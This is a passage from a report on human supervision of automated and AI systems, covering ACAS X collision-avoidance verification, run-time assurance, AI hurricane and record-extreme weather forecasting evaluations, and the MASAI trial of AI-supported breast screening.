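where *C* is the immediate cost, *P* is the chance of moving to state *s*′, the sum covers all possible next states, and the minimum covers all actions *a*′ available there. Dynamic programming solves this by working backwards from the moment when the aircraft pass.

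In a toy encounter, two aircraft pass each other after three steps. The state is the number of steps left and the vertical gap in levels. A gap of zero at the end means a collision, which carries a penalty of 100. At each step, the system can do nothing, or it can tell the pilot to move away from the other aircraft, which carries a penalty of 2. If the system does nothing, the gap has a 50% chance of staying the same, a 25% chance of growing by one level and a 25% chance of shrinking by one level. If the gap is already zero, a change in either direction makes it one. If the pilot manoeuvres, the gap has a 90% chance of growing by one level and otherwise stays the same.

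With one step left and a gap of zero, doing nothing costs 0.5 × 100 = 50, and manoeuvring costs 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 12. With a gap of one, the costs are 25 and 2. The lower figures, 12 and 2, then feed into the calculation for two steps left. At a gap of zero, doing nothing costs 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 2 = 7, and manoeuvring costs 2 + 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 2 = 5. The full table gives the cost of doing nothing, then of manoeuvring, with the better choice in bold:

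| Gap | 1 step left | 2 steps left | 3 steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 / **12** | 7 / **5** | **3.6** / 4.48 |
| 1 | 25 / **2** | 4 / **2.2** | **2.48** / 2.67 |
| 2 | **0** / 2 | **0.5** / 2 | **0.8** / 2.05 |

With three steps left, the system should wait, because the gap may open by itself. With two left, it should act if the gap is zero or one. This threshold is calculated from the probabilities and penalties that engineers supply, not chosen directly. The table is optimal only for those numbers. If the penalty for a manoeuvre is 10 instead of 2, the best policy is to wait until the last step. Starting from a gap of zero with two steps left, this raises the chance of a collision from 1% to 5%.

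*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) describes a simplified system inspired by ACAS X. Each state combines the relative altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose horizontal separation and the previous advisory. There are 36.4 million states, and a computer solved the problem in a few minutes. The real system's table is far larger. In flight, ACAS X looks up the entries surrounding the current state, interpolates between them and adjusts the result for factors such as the ground and coordination with other aircraft.

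### Checking 649 billion entries

No pilot or engineer can judge whether such a table is safe by reading it. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, worked with the developers to check the table another way, using a version called run 13. Their specification was that the aircraft must never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time. For each advisory, they derived a formula for its safe region, the set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory cannot break that rule. They proved the formulas correct with a computer proof tool, then compared them with the table's advisory at every grid point. The check is independent because the safe regions are derived from the physics of flight, not from the probabilities and costs used to compute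 the table.

The grid had 648,591,384,375 points. Assuming that pilots take three seconds to respond, at 97.7% of the points either the table's advisory was provably safe or no available advisory was. The remaining 15,160,434,734 points, or 2.3%, were counterexamples, where the table's advisory was not provably safe but another one was. Assuming an immediate response, counterexamples made up 2.4% of the points.

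In one counterexample, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet a minute towards another that is 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. If both continued, they would pass about 1,000 feet apart vertically. Instead, the pilot follows the table's advisory not to climb and levels off. About 20 seconds later, the aircraft are within 70 feet of each other vertically, with almost no horizontal separation. The main cause was a poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, which the developers then worked to improve.

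The percentages give very unusual encounters the same weight as common ones, so they are not a collision rate, and the 97.7% includes positions where no advisory would help. The model also assumes that a pilot follows the first advisory forever. ACAS X would often correct that advisory in time, so many counterexamples would end harmlessly. Other assumptions make the system look safer. The proof assumes perfect sensors and that neither aircraft turns, and it leaves out intruders with their own collision-avoidance system. The comparison also covered only the grid points, and interpolation between them can produce an advisory that none of the neighbouring points has.

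### The table as a neural network

Certified aircraft computers have little memory, so Julian and Kochenderfer trained small neural networks to imitate the table of their simplified system. This cut storage from 1.22 gigabytes to 103 kilobytes, and the networks gave the table's advisory 94.9% of the time. That average does not show whether the differences in the remaining 5% of cases matter.

To check whether the system could allow a near-collision, Julian and Kochenderfer divided encounters into 653,600 small cells. A verification tool determined which advisories the networks could give anywhere in each cell. A program used these advisories and the limits on how the aircraft could move to calculate every cell the encounter might reach one second later, then repeated the calculation from those cells. If the set of reachable cells stops changing without ever including a near-collision, the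 system is safe under the assumptions of the analysis.

The networks' safety proof succeeded for an intruder in level flight and a pilot who accelerates within set limits, but it failed when the pilot could take three seconds to respond. An aircraft told to descend might keep climbing because its pilot was still following an earlier advisory, and pass through the intruder's altitude. The networks would then reverse the advisory, the pilot would again respond late, and the cycle would repeat. The proof succeeded again with a rule against second reversals. For a second set of networks, which direct turns, the proof failed when position estimates could be off by 5%. A failed proof does not mean a collision would happen, because the method overestimates the range of positions the aircraft can reach.

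*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a presentation from the avionics company Collins Aerospace, describes a plainer fault in another collision-avoidance network, from Boeing. The network correctly turned away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction, but did not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum permitted distance.

### Run-time assurance

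A proof covers only the cases that meet its assumptions, so engineers can also guard a system while it operates. In run-time assurance, a simple monitor checks the main controller's plans and switches to a trusted fallback when a plan would break set limits. Jeannin and colleagues proposed a version for ACAS X in which software would compare each advisory with the safe regions and replace it if necessary.

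Cofer describes a demonstration with two aircraft. A neural network and a conventional backup planner each proposed a route around the intruding aircraft. The monitor predicted the paths of both aircraft, assessed whether they would stay far enough apart and chose which plan to follow. One test used a deliberately defective network. This design lets engineers verify only the monitor and the backup planner, which are much simpler than the network.

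In this arrangement, the monitor, the network and the backup may all rely on the same report of the intruder's position, so a false position affects all three. The monitor's prediction can also be wrong if the intruder turns unexpectedly. The monitor can enforce only specified limits, so a plan that keeps well clear of one aircraft may still lead into a hazard that the monitor does not track.

Timing is even harder, because the handover must happen while the fallback can still succeed. Suppose the fallback is a climb at 1,500 feet a minute, and the pilot responds after five seconds with the acceleration that TCAS expects. Gaining 300 feet then takes about 19 seconds. At the closing speed of the Überlingen aircraft, the monitor would have to act when the two planes were almost 7 km apart, long before it was certain that the main controller had failed. A limit early enough to leave the fallback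 sufficient time therefore wastes much of the better controller's skill. Switching mid-encounter could also recreate the problem at Überlingen if the fallback chose the direction that the other aircraft was already taking.

### No instructions near the ground

TCAS issues no resolution advisories below 900 feet when an aircraft is descending or below 1,100 feet when it is climbing. Its designers accepted this gap to limit nuisance alerts near airports, where aircraft routinely fly close together.

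On the night of 29 January 2025, an airliner approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport collided with a US Army helicopter, killing 67 people. *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), from the US accident investigation board (NTSB), blames failures by the aviation regulator and the army in airspace design, oversight and risk management. The two crews had to rely on sight to avoid each other. TCAS gave the airliner's crew a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision, but the aircraft was too low for it to issue instructions to climb or descend. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* adds that the helicopter had no integrated traffic alerts and that its crew believed they had the airliner in sight.

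ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airliners, currently has the same altitude limits as TCAS. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026) presents the investigators' simulations. In the accident's circumstances, ACAS Xa gave its traffic advisory eight seconds earlier than TCAS. Lowering the limit for resolution advisories to 300 feet cut the risk of a near-collision by more than 90%. Fitting the helicopter with a development version of ACAS Xr, which is for rotorcraft, cut the risk by more than 50%, even with the airliner's old TCAS limits.

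These results strongly support revising the limits, though the right altitude also depends on how many false alerts crews would get while landing. The investigators recommended lower limits for ACAS Xa. The NTSB objected that a bill before Congress would require only a study of whether lower limits were feasible.

Jeannin and colleagues expected ACAS X to enter operation around 2020. By January 2026 the US regulator had approved the standards for ACAS Xa but did not require airlines to install it, and TCAS remained the mandatory system. ACAS Xr was still in development. ACAS Xu, the version for drones, has flown in demonstrations on a NASA aircraft. *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026), from the North American pilots' union ALPA, reports that the investigators want ACAS X on new and existing aircraft.

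### When should the machine have the last word?

The Überlingen collision shows that pilots need a single authority, but not whether it should be TCAS or the controller. The aircraft collided because the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller. They would have passed safely if both crews had obeyed TCAS. They would also have passed safely if the Boeing had ignored TCAS and stayed level, because the Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, more than the 1,000 feet of separation the controller wanted.

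TCAS takes priority because there is little time to avoid a collision and the computer usually has better information than the pilot about the other aircraft. A controller who is busy elsewhere may notice a conflict late, and needs a free radio channel to warn each crew in turn. TCAS gives both crews coordinated instructions at almost the same moment. Its task is also narrow enough to specify in feet and seconds. A pilot who stops to judge an advisory uses up the time it needs to work. The rule still lets a pilot who knows more refuse an advisory that would endanger the aircraft. Warnings from other systems can also take priority over TCAS. The Tupolev's manual, for example, gave priority to warnings about the ground.

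These reasons are weaker if the other aircraft has no compatible system, since its pilot may do anything. They would also be weak if TCAS often gave bad instructions. Larger American airliners have had to carry it since 1993, long enough for engineers to learn how it fails, but the Überlingen collision still happened two years after the reversal flaw was discovered. A warning system without such a record deserves less deference. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, was right to disbelieve a missile alarm from such a system in 1983. ACAS X inherits TCAS's trained pilots and its place in the rules, but not the record of its logic. The case for obeying ACAS X's table therefore has to rest more on simulations and proofs until it has flown long enough to have its own record.

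## Weather and hurricane forecasting

Hurricane forecasters have hours to weigh what a computer model predicts, and within a week they can see how good the forecast was. They can therefore supervise AI models in a way that few other professions can. They run the AI models alongside older ones, score all of them against what happened, and write the official forecast themselves. The scores are good evidence of how a model will handle ordinary storms, but much weaker evidence of how it will handle weather more extreme than anything on record, when a wrong forecast may cause the most deaths.

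### Physics-based and AI forecasts

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and estimates the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity in each cell from observations. It then solves the equations of motion to calculate how these change over the next few minutes, and repeats the calculation until it reaches the forecast time. The usual standard for comparison is the model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose most detailed single run is called HRES. Small errors in the starting conditions grow, so ECMWF also runs an ensemble of 50 forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. If a storm hits a city in ten of the 50 forecasts, that suggests a 20% chance that it will hit.

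Purely AI-based models solve no equations of motion. Most learn from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past global weather, usually from 1979 onwards. A neural network *M* with adjustable parameters *θ* takes the state of the atmosphere, *x*, and typically predicts the state six hours later:

*x*(*t* + 6 h) = *M*(*x*(*t*), *θ*).

Training adjusts *θ* to bring the predictions as close as possible to ERA5. For a five-day forecast, the network runs 20 times, with each run after the first starting from the previous output. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) report in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* that such models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics-based ones.

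Older AI models are deterministic, meaning they produce a single forecast. Developers usually train them to minimise squared error, which favours the average of the likely outcomes. If a day will reach either 30°C or 40°C, with equal probability, the forecast that minimises squared error is 35°C, which will not happen. Newer probabilistic models, including Google DeepMind's GenCast and WeatherNext 2, produce an ensemble of forecasts, some of which can reach 40°C.

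### The 2026 hurricane season

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) began using Google DeepMind's hurricane model in its official forecasts in 2025. That season the model predicted storms' tracks slightly better than the NHC did 12 to 72 hours ahead, according to EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026). In the 2026 season up to 6 September, the model's track forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific beat those of every other publicly available model, and they beat the NHC's by up to 30% at five days. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports these results from scores compiled by James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief.

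Those scores include no Atlantic hurricane. The season's first, Isaias, formed only on 7 October (CBS News, *Isaias becomes first hurricane of 2026 Atlantic season, threatens northern Gulf Coast*, 2026). It was a good test because the models' forecasts differed. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that the physics-based models favoured a weaker, slower storm heading for Louisiana or Mississippi, while the AI models favoured a stronger, faster one heading for Alabama or the Florida Panhandle.

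On 7 October the National Hurricane Center moved its forecast track east, though not as far east as DeepMind's, and issued watches along the coast. Early the next morning, its *Hurricane Isaias Forecast Discussion* (2026) explained that the official track relied on the average of DeepMind's ensemble and the corrected consensus because they had been the most accurate sources that year. The corrected consensus combines the best models and adjusts for their biases.

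Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, on the evening of 9 October with winds of 105 mph. An analysis by the weather company HurriLab found that DeepMind's models came closest to the landfall location and, three days ahead, predicted the time to within a few hours. The European and American physics-based ensembles predicted landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late. The official forecast track issued about 40 hours before landfall crossed the coast roughly 100 km west of Destin. But the hurricane warning stretched from Ocean Springs, Mississippi, to well east of Destin, so people in the storm's path were still warned.

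DeepMind's lead is weaker on intensity, the strength of a storm's winds. Up to early September, its model roughly matched the NHC's official intensity forecasts, and the corrected consensus beat both. NHC director Michael Brennan told Meszaros (*How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026) that the NHC's blended forecast also beat DeepMind's on the intensity of Isaias.

One reason for the difference is that the large-scale winds that steer a hurricane are common in the training data, as Sun and colleagues point out. The strongest winds occupy a small area near the centre, but ERA5's grid cells are about 28 km wide. ERA5 understates the peak winds of tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons), so a network that reproduced it perfectly would still forecast peak winds that were too weak.

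ECMWF's own AI model forecast tracks well in 2025 but underestimated intensity so badly that, according to Lowry, a simple forecast based on past averages would have done better. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a statistical correction that cut the intensity error by a factor of three when its developers tested it on the 2025 storms. The correction applied only to the model's single run, not to the ensemble forecasts that professionals rely on more. Developers can find and fix an error this way relatively easily if it recurs in storm after storm, but they have no data to calibrate a correction for an error that appears only in unprecedented storms.

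### Records in heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on unprecedented weather, using cases that broke local records. For every land cell in ERA5 outside Antarctica, each about 28 km across at the equator, the researchers found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind for each calendar month, using data from 1979 to 2017. They then checked midnight and noon UTC in 2020 for values beyond those limits and found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each cell is counted separately at each time, so one heatwave can supply thousands of records.

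Zhang and colleagues compared HRES with three deterministic AI models: DeepMind's GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, and Fuxi, from a team in Shanghai. Over the whole year, the AI models beat HRES at most lead times, except Pangu-Weather on temperature. On record-breaking weather, HRES beat all three at almost every lead time, with the widest gap in short-range forecasts. The AI models forecast too few records, underestimated temperatures in record heat and overestimated them in record cold. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. The results for 2018 showed the same pattern.

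Average scores can hide such failures because records are rare. Across 244,450 land cells, each counted twice a day, only about one in 1,100 cases in 2020 was a heat record. Suppose a model's typical error is 1°C on ordinary days and 5°C on record days. Its overall root mean square error, the usual measure, would be 1.01°C, only about 1% higher than if its error were 1°C on record days too.

The three AI models also tended to forecast records at the same places and times. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models err on the same events, perhaps because they learned from the same data. Accurate models would also agree about when records would fall, so this overlap alone is weak evidence of shared errors. All three models also underestimated the records, which is stronger evidence. A forecaster who compared only these models could have mistaken their agreement for confirmation.

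### Does this show a failure to extrapolate?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the growing errors to a failure to extrapolate beyond the training data, as if the models' forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme weather in that data. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, object that a perfect forecast of the average would produce the same pattern. Suppose a day's temperature is equally likely to be 32, 34, 36, 38 or 40°C, and the local record is 37°C. The best forecast of the average is 36°C. A temperature of 38°C would break the record by one degree and exceed the forecast by two, while 40°C would break the record by three degrees and exceed the forecast by four. The error grows with the margin even though the average was forecast perfectly.

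HRES does not have this disadvantage, because it calculates one possible course of the weather instead of an average, and that course can include extremes. Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of the objection and repeated the comparison on cases where both HRES and GraphCast had forecast a record. This avoids selecting cases by their outcome, and HRES still did better.

But Zhang and colleagues also used different reference datasets for different models. They checked the standard AI models against ERA5, and HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current conditions from which HRES starts. This is common practice, meant to avoid penalising a model for small systematic differences between the datasets. They also tested versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the operational analysis, and HRES did better. However, when Van Velthoven and colleagues judged all the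 models against ERA5, the three AI models had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records two days ahead. HRES did better on these records only when the operational analysis was the reference. For wind, HRES had smaller errors on observed records with either dataset. Zhang and colleagues' finding is therefore better supported for the strength of record winds than for temperature.

The models in that test are also older than today's leading models, as Uppsala University researcher Leonardo Olivetti pointed out to Tandon (2026) in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*. Erich Fischer, one of Zhang's co-authors, called the results a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly.

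### Tests of newer models

Newer models have done much better. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, compared GenCast and WeatherNext 2 with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. They also tested the ECMWF ensemble after a standard statistical correction that weather services often apply before issuing a forecast.

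They scored forecasts of whether a record would be broken mainly with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the record is broken and 0 if it is not. Lower scores are better. A 20% forecast scores 0.64 if the record is broken and 0.04 if it is not. The score therefore penalises both missed records and false alarms.

| Ensemble | Heat records above every forecast in the ensemble | Records observed for each one forecast | Improvement in Brier score, three days ahead |
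|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | 1.48 | – |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 | 14% |
| GenCast | 11–21% | about 0.95 | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 0.97 | 24% |

During the July 2022 heatwave, the temperature in London exceeded every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, even 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles gave substantial probability to temperatures near the one observed. The statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses to about the AI models' level, but it also made the ensemble forecast too many records.

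The results also depended on the dataset. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records for 2022 and the operational analysis 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The two AI models clearly beat the physics-based ensemble when Wessel and colleagues used the operational analysis, which developers had used to fine-tune the models. Against ERA5 the results were mixed. The AI models also did better against readings from 5,778 weather stations, which neither model had trained on directly. Even so, about half of the stations' heat records were above every AI forecast, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble.

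Van Velthoven and colleagues measured how far each record was broken, in units of the normal year-to-year variation in that month's extreme at that place. They tested four AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2, on weather from 2022. When judged against ERA5, all four beat the physics-based ensemble at the record threshold for both heat and cold, and their lead on heat grew at thresholds beyond the record. For heat records broken by at least two units, WeatherNext 2's two-day forecasts scored 61% better than the physics-based ensemble's.

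That figure should be treated with caution, because only 28 cases of heat were so extreme, and neighbouring cases may belong to the same heatwave. WeatherNext 2 scored better because it gave fewer false alarms. The physics-based ensemble forecast such heat more than eight times as often as it occurred, perhaps partly because its typical temperatures differ from ERA5's. On the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse than the ensemble's. Scoring only the cases that happened favours a model that forecasts extremes too often, so this does not prove that the ensemble was better. It does show that a model can earn a better overall score without better forecasts of the disasters that occur. Officials who fear a missed heatwave far more than a false alarm need both the overall score and the score on the extreme heat that occurred.

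Extreme cold gave the opposite result. When it occurred, WeatherNext 2's error was about half that of the physics-based ensemble. Wind was harder for the AI models. Only one of the four, ArchesWeatherGen, stayed ahead at every lead time and every margin. In ten-day forecasts, WeatherNext 2 predicted the most extreme winds more than five times as often as they occurred.

The results for tropical cyclones resemble those of the 2026 season. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard et al., 2026) compared forecasts of 41 storms from 2025. In about 90% of cases, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave a higher probability to the storm's actual positions than the physics-based ensemble did. But FGN tended to underestimate the strongest winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed closer to the reference.

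These tests show that AI models can forecast some weather that breaks local records. They do not show what happens when a storm is stronger than any in the training data. The models train on data from the whole world, so a temperature that would set a record in London may already be common in the data from Madrid.

### Removing the strongest storms from training

Sun and colleagues tested how well an AI weather model forecasts strong hurricanes when its training data contains none. They used FourCastNet, an early model that takes little compute to train. From its training data they removed every moment when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, roughly the level of a Category 3 storm in the ERA5 dataset. For comparison with this version, which lost a quarter of its data, they trained a second with the same amount removed at random but all the strong storms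 kept, and a third on the full data. They trained each version five times from different random starting points and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms, the strongest class, from 2018 to 2023.

The versions with strong storms in their training data forecast the 20 storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong storms failed. As a storm approached the maximum strength in its training data, the forecast intensification slowed sharply. If a storm was already stronger than that when the forecast began, the model predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, it forecast a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5, with no sign in the forecast that it was wrong.

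Ordinary scores would not have exposed the failure, because the version trained without strong storms matched the others on global weather, weaker storms and the tracks of the Category 5 storms. Checking the physics would not have helped either. In a real hurricane, the pressure difference between the centre and the surroundings balances the other forces on the circling air. None of the versions tested for this balance reproduced it within about 200 km of the centre, including the one that forecast intensity well.

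This is stronger evidence of a failure to extrapolate than the growing errors on records. All the versions were tested on the same 20 storms, so the choice of extreme cases cannot explain the difference between them.

The experiment also gives some reason for optimism. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, the model could still forecast Category 5 storms there, though less well than with the full training data, apparently because it had learned from storms in other oceans. Storms outside the tropics with similarly low pressures did not help, because they form in a different way. Zhang and colleagues mention a possible real example of such transfer in GraphCast, which predicted the unprecedented 2024 rain in Dubai well, perhaps because similar weather had occurred elsewhere.

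FourCastNet is deterministic and much older than today's leading models, so newer ones may extrapolate better. Sun and colleagues expect the same limit in any model that learns the same way, but they tested only one. Wessel and colleagues recommend more experiments that remove extreme events from training. Until someone runs these experiments on current models, success in forecasting local records is only indirect evidence of how the models would handle a storm unlike any in the training data.

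### How forecasters supervise the models

The NHC updates its forecasts every six hours during a hurricane, and its forecasters compare AI and physics-based models each time. They also have evidence that doesn't come from a model. During Isaias, an aircraft dropped an instrument into the storm, and its wind measurements led the NHC to upgrade Isaias to a hurricane. A second aircraft's radar then showed how well the storm's layers lined up, which affects how fast it can strengthen.

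Forecasters can score a five-day track forecast against the storm's actual path five days later, so they can see which model is doing best in the current season. The corrected consensus uses these scores to adjust for the models' biases as the season goes on. Frequent scoring also gives forecasters a reason to trust a model they cannot explain. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that it was uncomfortable not to know why the AI model gets the right answer.

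Scores can become outdated when models change quickly. Developers can update an AI model within weeks or months, while physics-based models get a new version at most once a year. An update may fix one error and introduce another, so last season's scores may describe a model that forecasters no longer use. Research on extremes lags even further. The tests of WeatherNext 2 on record heat, which used forecasts for 2022, appeared in October 2026, when Google was already running an experimental WeatherNext 3.

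Forecasters also deliberately change their forecasts more slowly than the models do. A model's track may jump west in one run and back east in the next. If the NHC followed every jump, a county might order an evacuation, cancel it and order it again. Forecasters therefore make small adjustments until they are confident a shift is real. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts at first jumped around far more than the NHC's, although DeepMind's track errors were substantially smaller overall.

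The NHC accepts some loss of accuracy in exchange for this continuity. DeepMind's 30% lead therefore partly reflects a difference in aims, though Franklin's scores do not show how much. The NHC also already uses DeepMind's forecasts, combining them with less accurate models and human judgement to produce its official track. It is not surprising that this track is less accurate than DeepMind's alone, and the result is consistent with the pooled experiments on people working with AI. But a county official needs a forecast steady enough to act on, and track error does not measure steadiness.

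### What would disappear with the physics-based models

The main argument for retiring physics-based models is cost. These models need supercomputers, while an AI model can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor. If AI models are better at forecasting both ordinary weather and most record-breaking weather, a weather service might save a great deal of money, or spend it on more observations.

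Today's AI models still depend on physics-based ones. Most start each forecast from an estimate of current conditions that ECMWF or another centre makes by combining observations with a physics-based model. ERA5, the main source of training data, is made in a similar way. Some new AI models forecast directly from observations, but until they can replace these estimates, a weather service that gave up physics-based forecasts would still need the rest of the system.

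Retiring the physics-based models would also remove a comparatively independent check on the AI models. The equations of motion still hold in record-breaking weather, so a physics-based model has no built-in reason to fail there. Physics-based models also make different errors from AI models. During Isaias, they were wrong about the landfall, but forecasters learned from their disagreement with the AI models that the track was uncertain. Three AI models trained on ERA5 might all agree and be wrong, just as different Go programs misjudge the same ring-shaped groups. The independence is only partial, since an error in the starting conditions affects both kinds of model.

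Physics-based models can also produce examples of weather that has never happened. Sun et al. and Zhang et al. both suggest using them to simulate extreme but physically possible events and adding these simulations to the training data. Future AI models might therefore need physics-based models most for storms that are missing from the historical record.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that governments keep funding both AI and physics-based models and run them in parallel. The newer tests weaken their claim that physics-based models are better at forecasting record-breaking weather, but the recommendation largely holds because a less accurate model can still be a useful check. A weather service could test whether the physics-based ensemble is a useful check by looking at the AI models' worst forecasts and counting how often the ensemble included what happened. If it hardly ever did, the case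 for funding both would be much weaker.

### When to overrule a model with a better record

Forecasters have little reason to overrule a good model just because its forecast looks strange or most weaker models disagree with it. Forecasters who had sided with the established physics-based models on Isaias would have moved the forecast track towards Louisiana. When a model has a known bias, such as ECMWF's underestimates of intensity, a tested correction is better than a forecaster's judgement in each storm, because developers can check the correction against past storms first. Forecasters have a stronger reason to intervene when an aircraft has just taken measurements that are missing from the model's starting conditions.

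The hardest case is a storm that may be stronger than any in the training data. The model's past scores are then a poor guide, and Sun and colleagues' experiment suggests that its forecast may look normal. Forecasters can still look for warning signs outside the model. For example, a physics-based ensemble might predict a storm stronger than any in the training data while the AI forecast levels off near the strongest storms in that data.

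Even then, the forecaster can combine the models' forecasts without deciding which model is right. Suppose the AI model gives a 2% chance that a Category 5 hurricane will hit a city and the physics-based ensemble gives 30%. A forecaster who gives the AI model four times as much weight would put the chance at 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30%, or 7.6%. As in the arithmetic of review, the threshold for acting depends on how much worse a missed disaster is than a false alarm. If evacuating does a twentieth of the harm it would prevent in a hit, it is worthwhile when the chance of a hit is above 5%. The city should therefore evacuate, even though the forecaster trusts the AI model more and would still draw its track on the map.

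In this example, giving the physics-based ensemble more than about 11% of the weight would justify the evacuation. Forecasters cannot use routine scores to decide whether to give it that much, because those scores come from storms unlike this one. Repeating Sun and colleagues' experiment on the models now in use would give forecasters a better basis for choosing the weight before such a storm arrives.

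## Reading medical images

Anyone supervising AI in breast screening gets slow feedback. A radiologist who clears a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, may wait up to two years to learn that the woman had cancer, whereas a hurricane forecaster learns within a week how good a forecast was. A fault in the AI could therefore affect many women before the harm shows. However, doctors can run randomised trials, and one trial has compared screening with and without AI in more than 100,000 women.

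### From two readers to one

In many screening programmes, including Germany's, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. If they disagree, a consensus meeting may decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Each radiologist reads hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer, and programmes are short of radiologists, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

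The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could take over part of this work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

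*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported how many cancers each group's screening found and how much reading it took. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next screening, or within two years of the last screening.

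| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

In one trial, AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms and 44% less reading. Two non-randomised studies cited in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* found increases of 17% and 18%, so the trial's gain is probably not due to chance.

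The result for interval cancers is less clear. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases". The count was lower with AI support, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The study was designed to show that AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse, and it did.

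Interval cancers are also an imperfect measure of mistakes, because some grow quickly after the screening or don't show up on a mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in 37 cases (31%).

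By the end of follow-up in the MASAI trial, doctors had diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other group. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, and the gap is rather large for chance. Some of the undiagnosed cancers in the second group may be growing slowly and will be found at a later screening. Others might never cause harm, in which case the AI group's extra diagnoses include some overdiagnosis. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

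The European panel thinks the extra cancers reflect a real benefit because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Cancers caught early should have these features, but cancers that would never have spread can have them too. Overdiagnosis would also inflate the AI group's sensitivity, since every cancer found at screening counts as a success. The trial therefore supports replacing most second readings with AI, but it doesn't yet show how many women live longer as a result.

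### Is the AI better than a specialist?

AI finds cancer in mammograms about as well as a specialist, so it is not superhuman by this report's definition. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* says that AI detected cancer about as well as breast radiologists in retrospective studies. MASAI cannot show that AI alone is better than a specialist, because a radiologist took part in every reading.

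The systems also perform similarly. A common measure is the chance that a system gives a random mammogram with cancer a higher score than a random one without. Guessing would achieve 0.5 on this measure, and a perfect system would achieve 1. On data from Norway's screening programme, a newer version of Transpara achieved 0.928, and three other AI systems achieved between 0.921 and 0.928. *Performance across different versions* suggests that AI working alone may have plateaued, and that the remaining task is to find the best way to combine it with radiologists.

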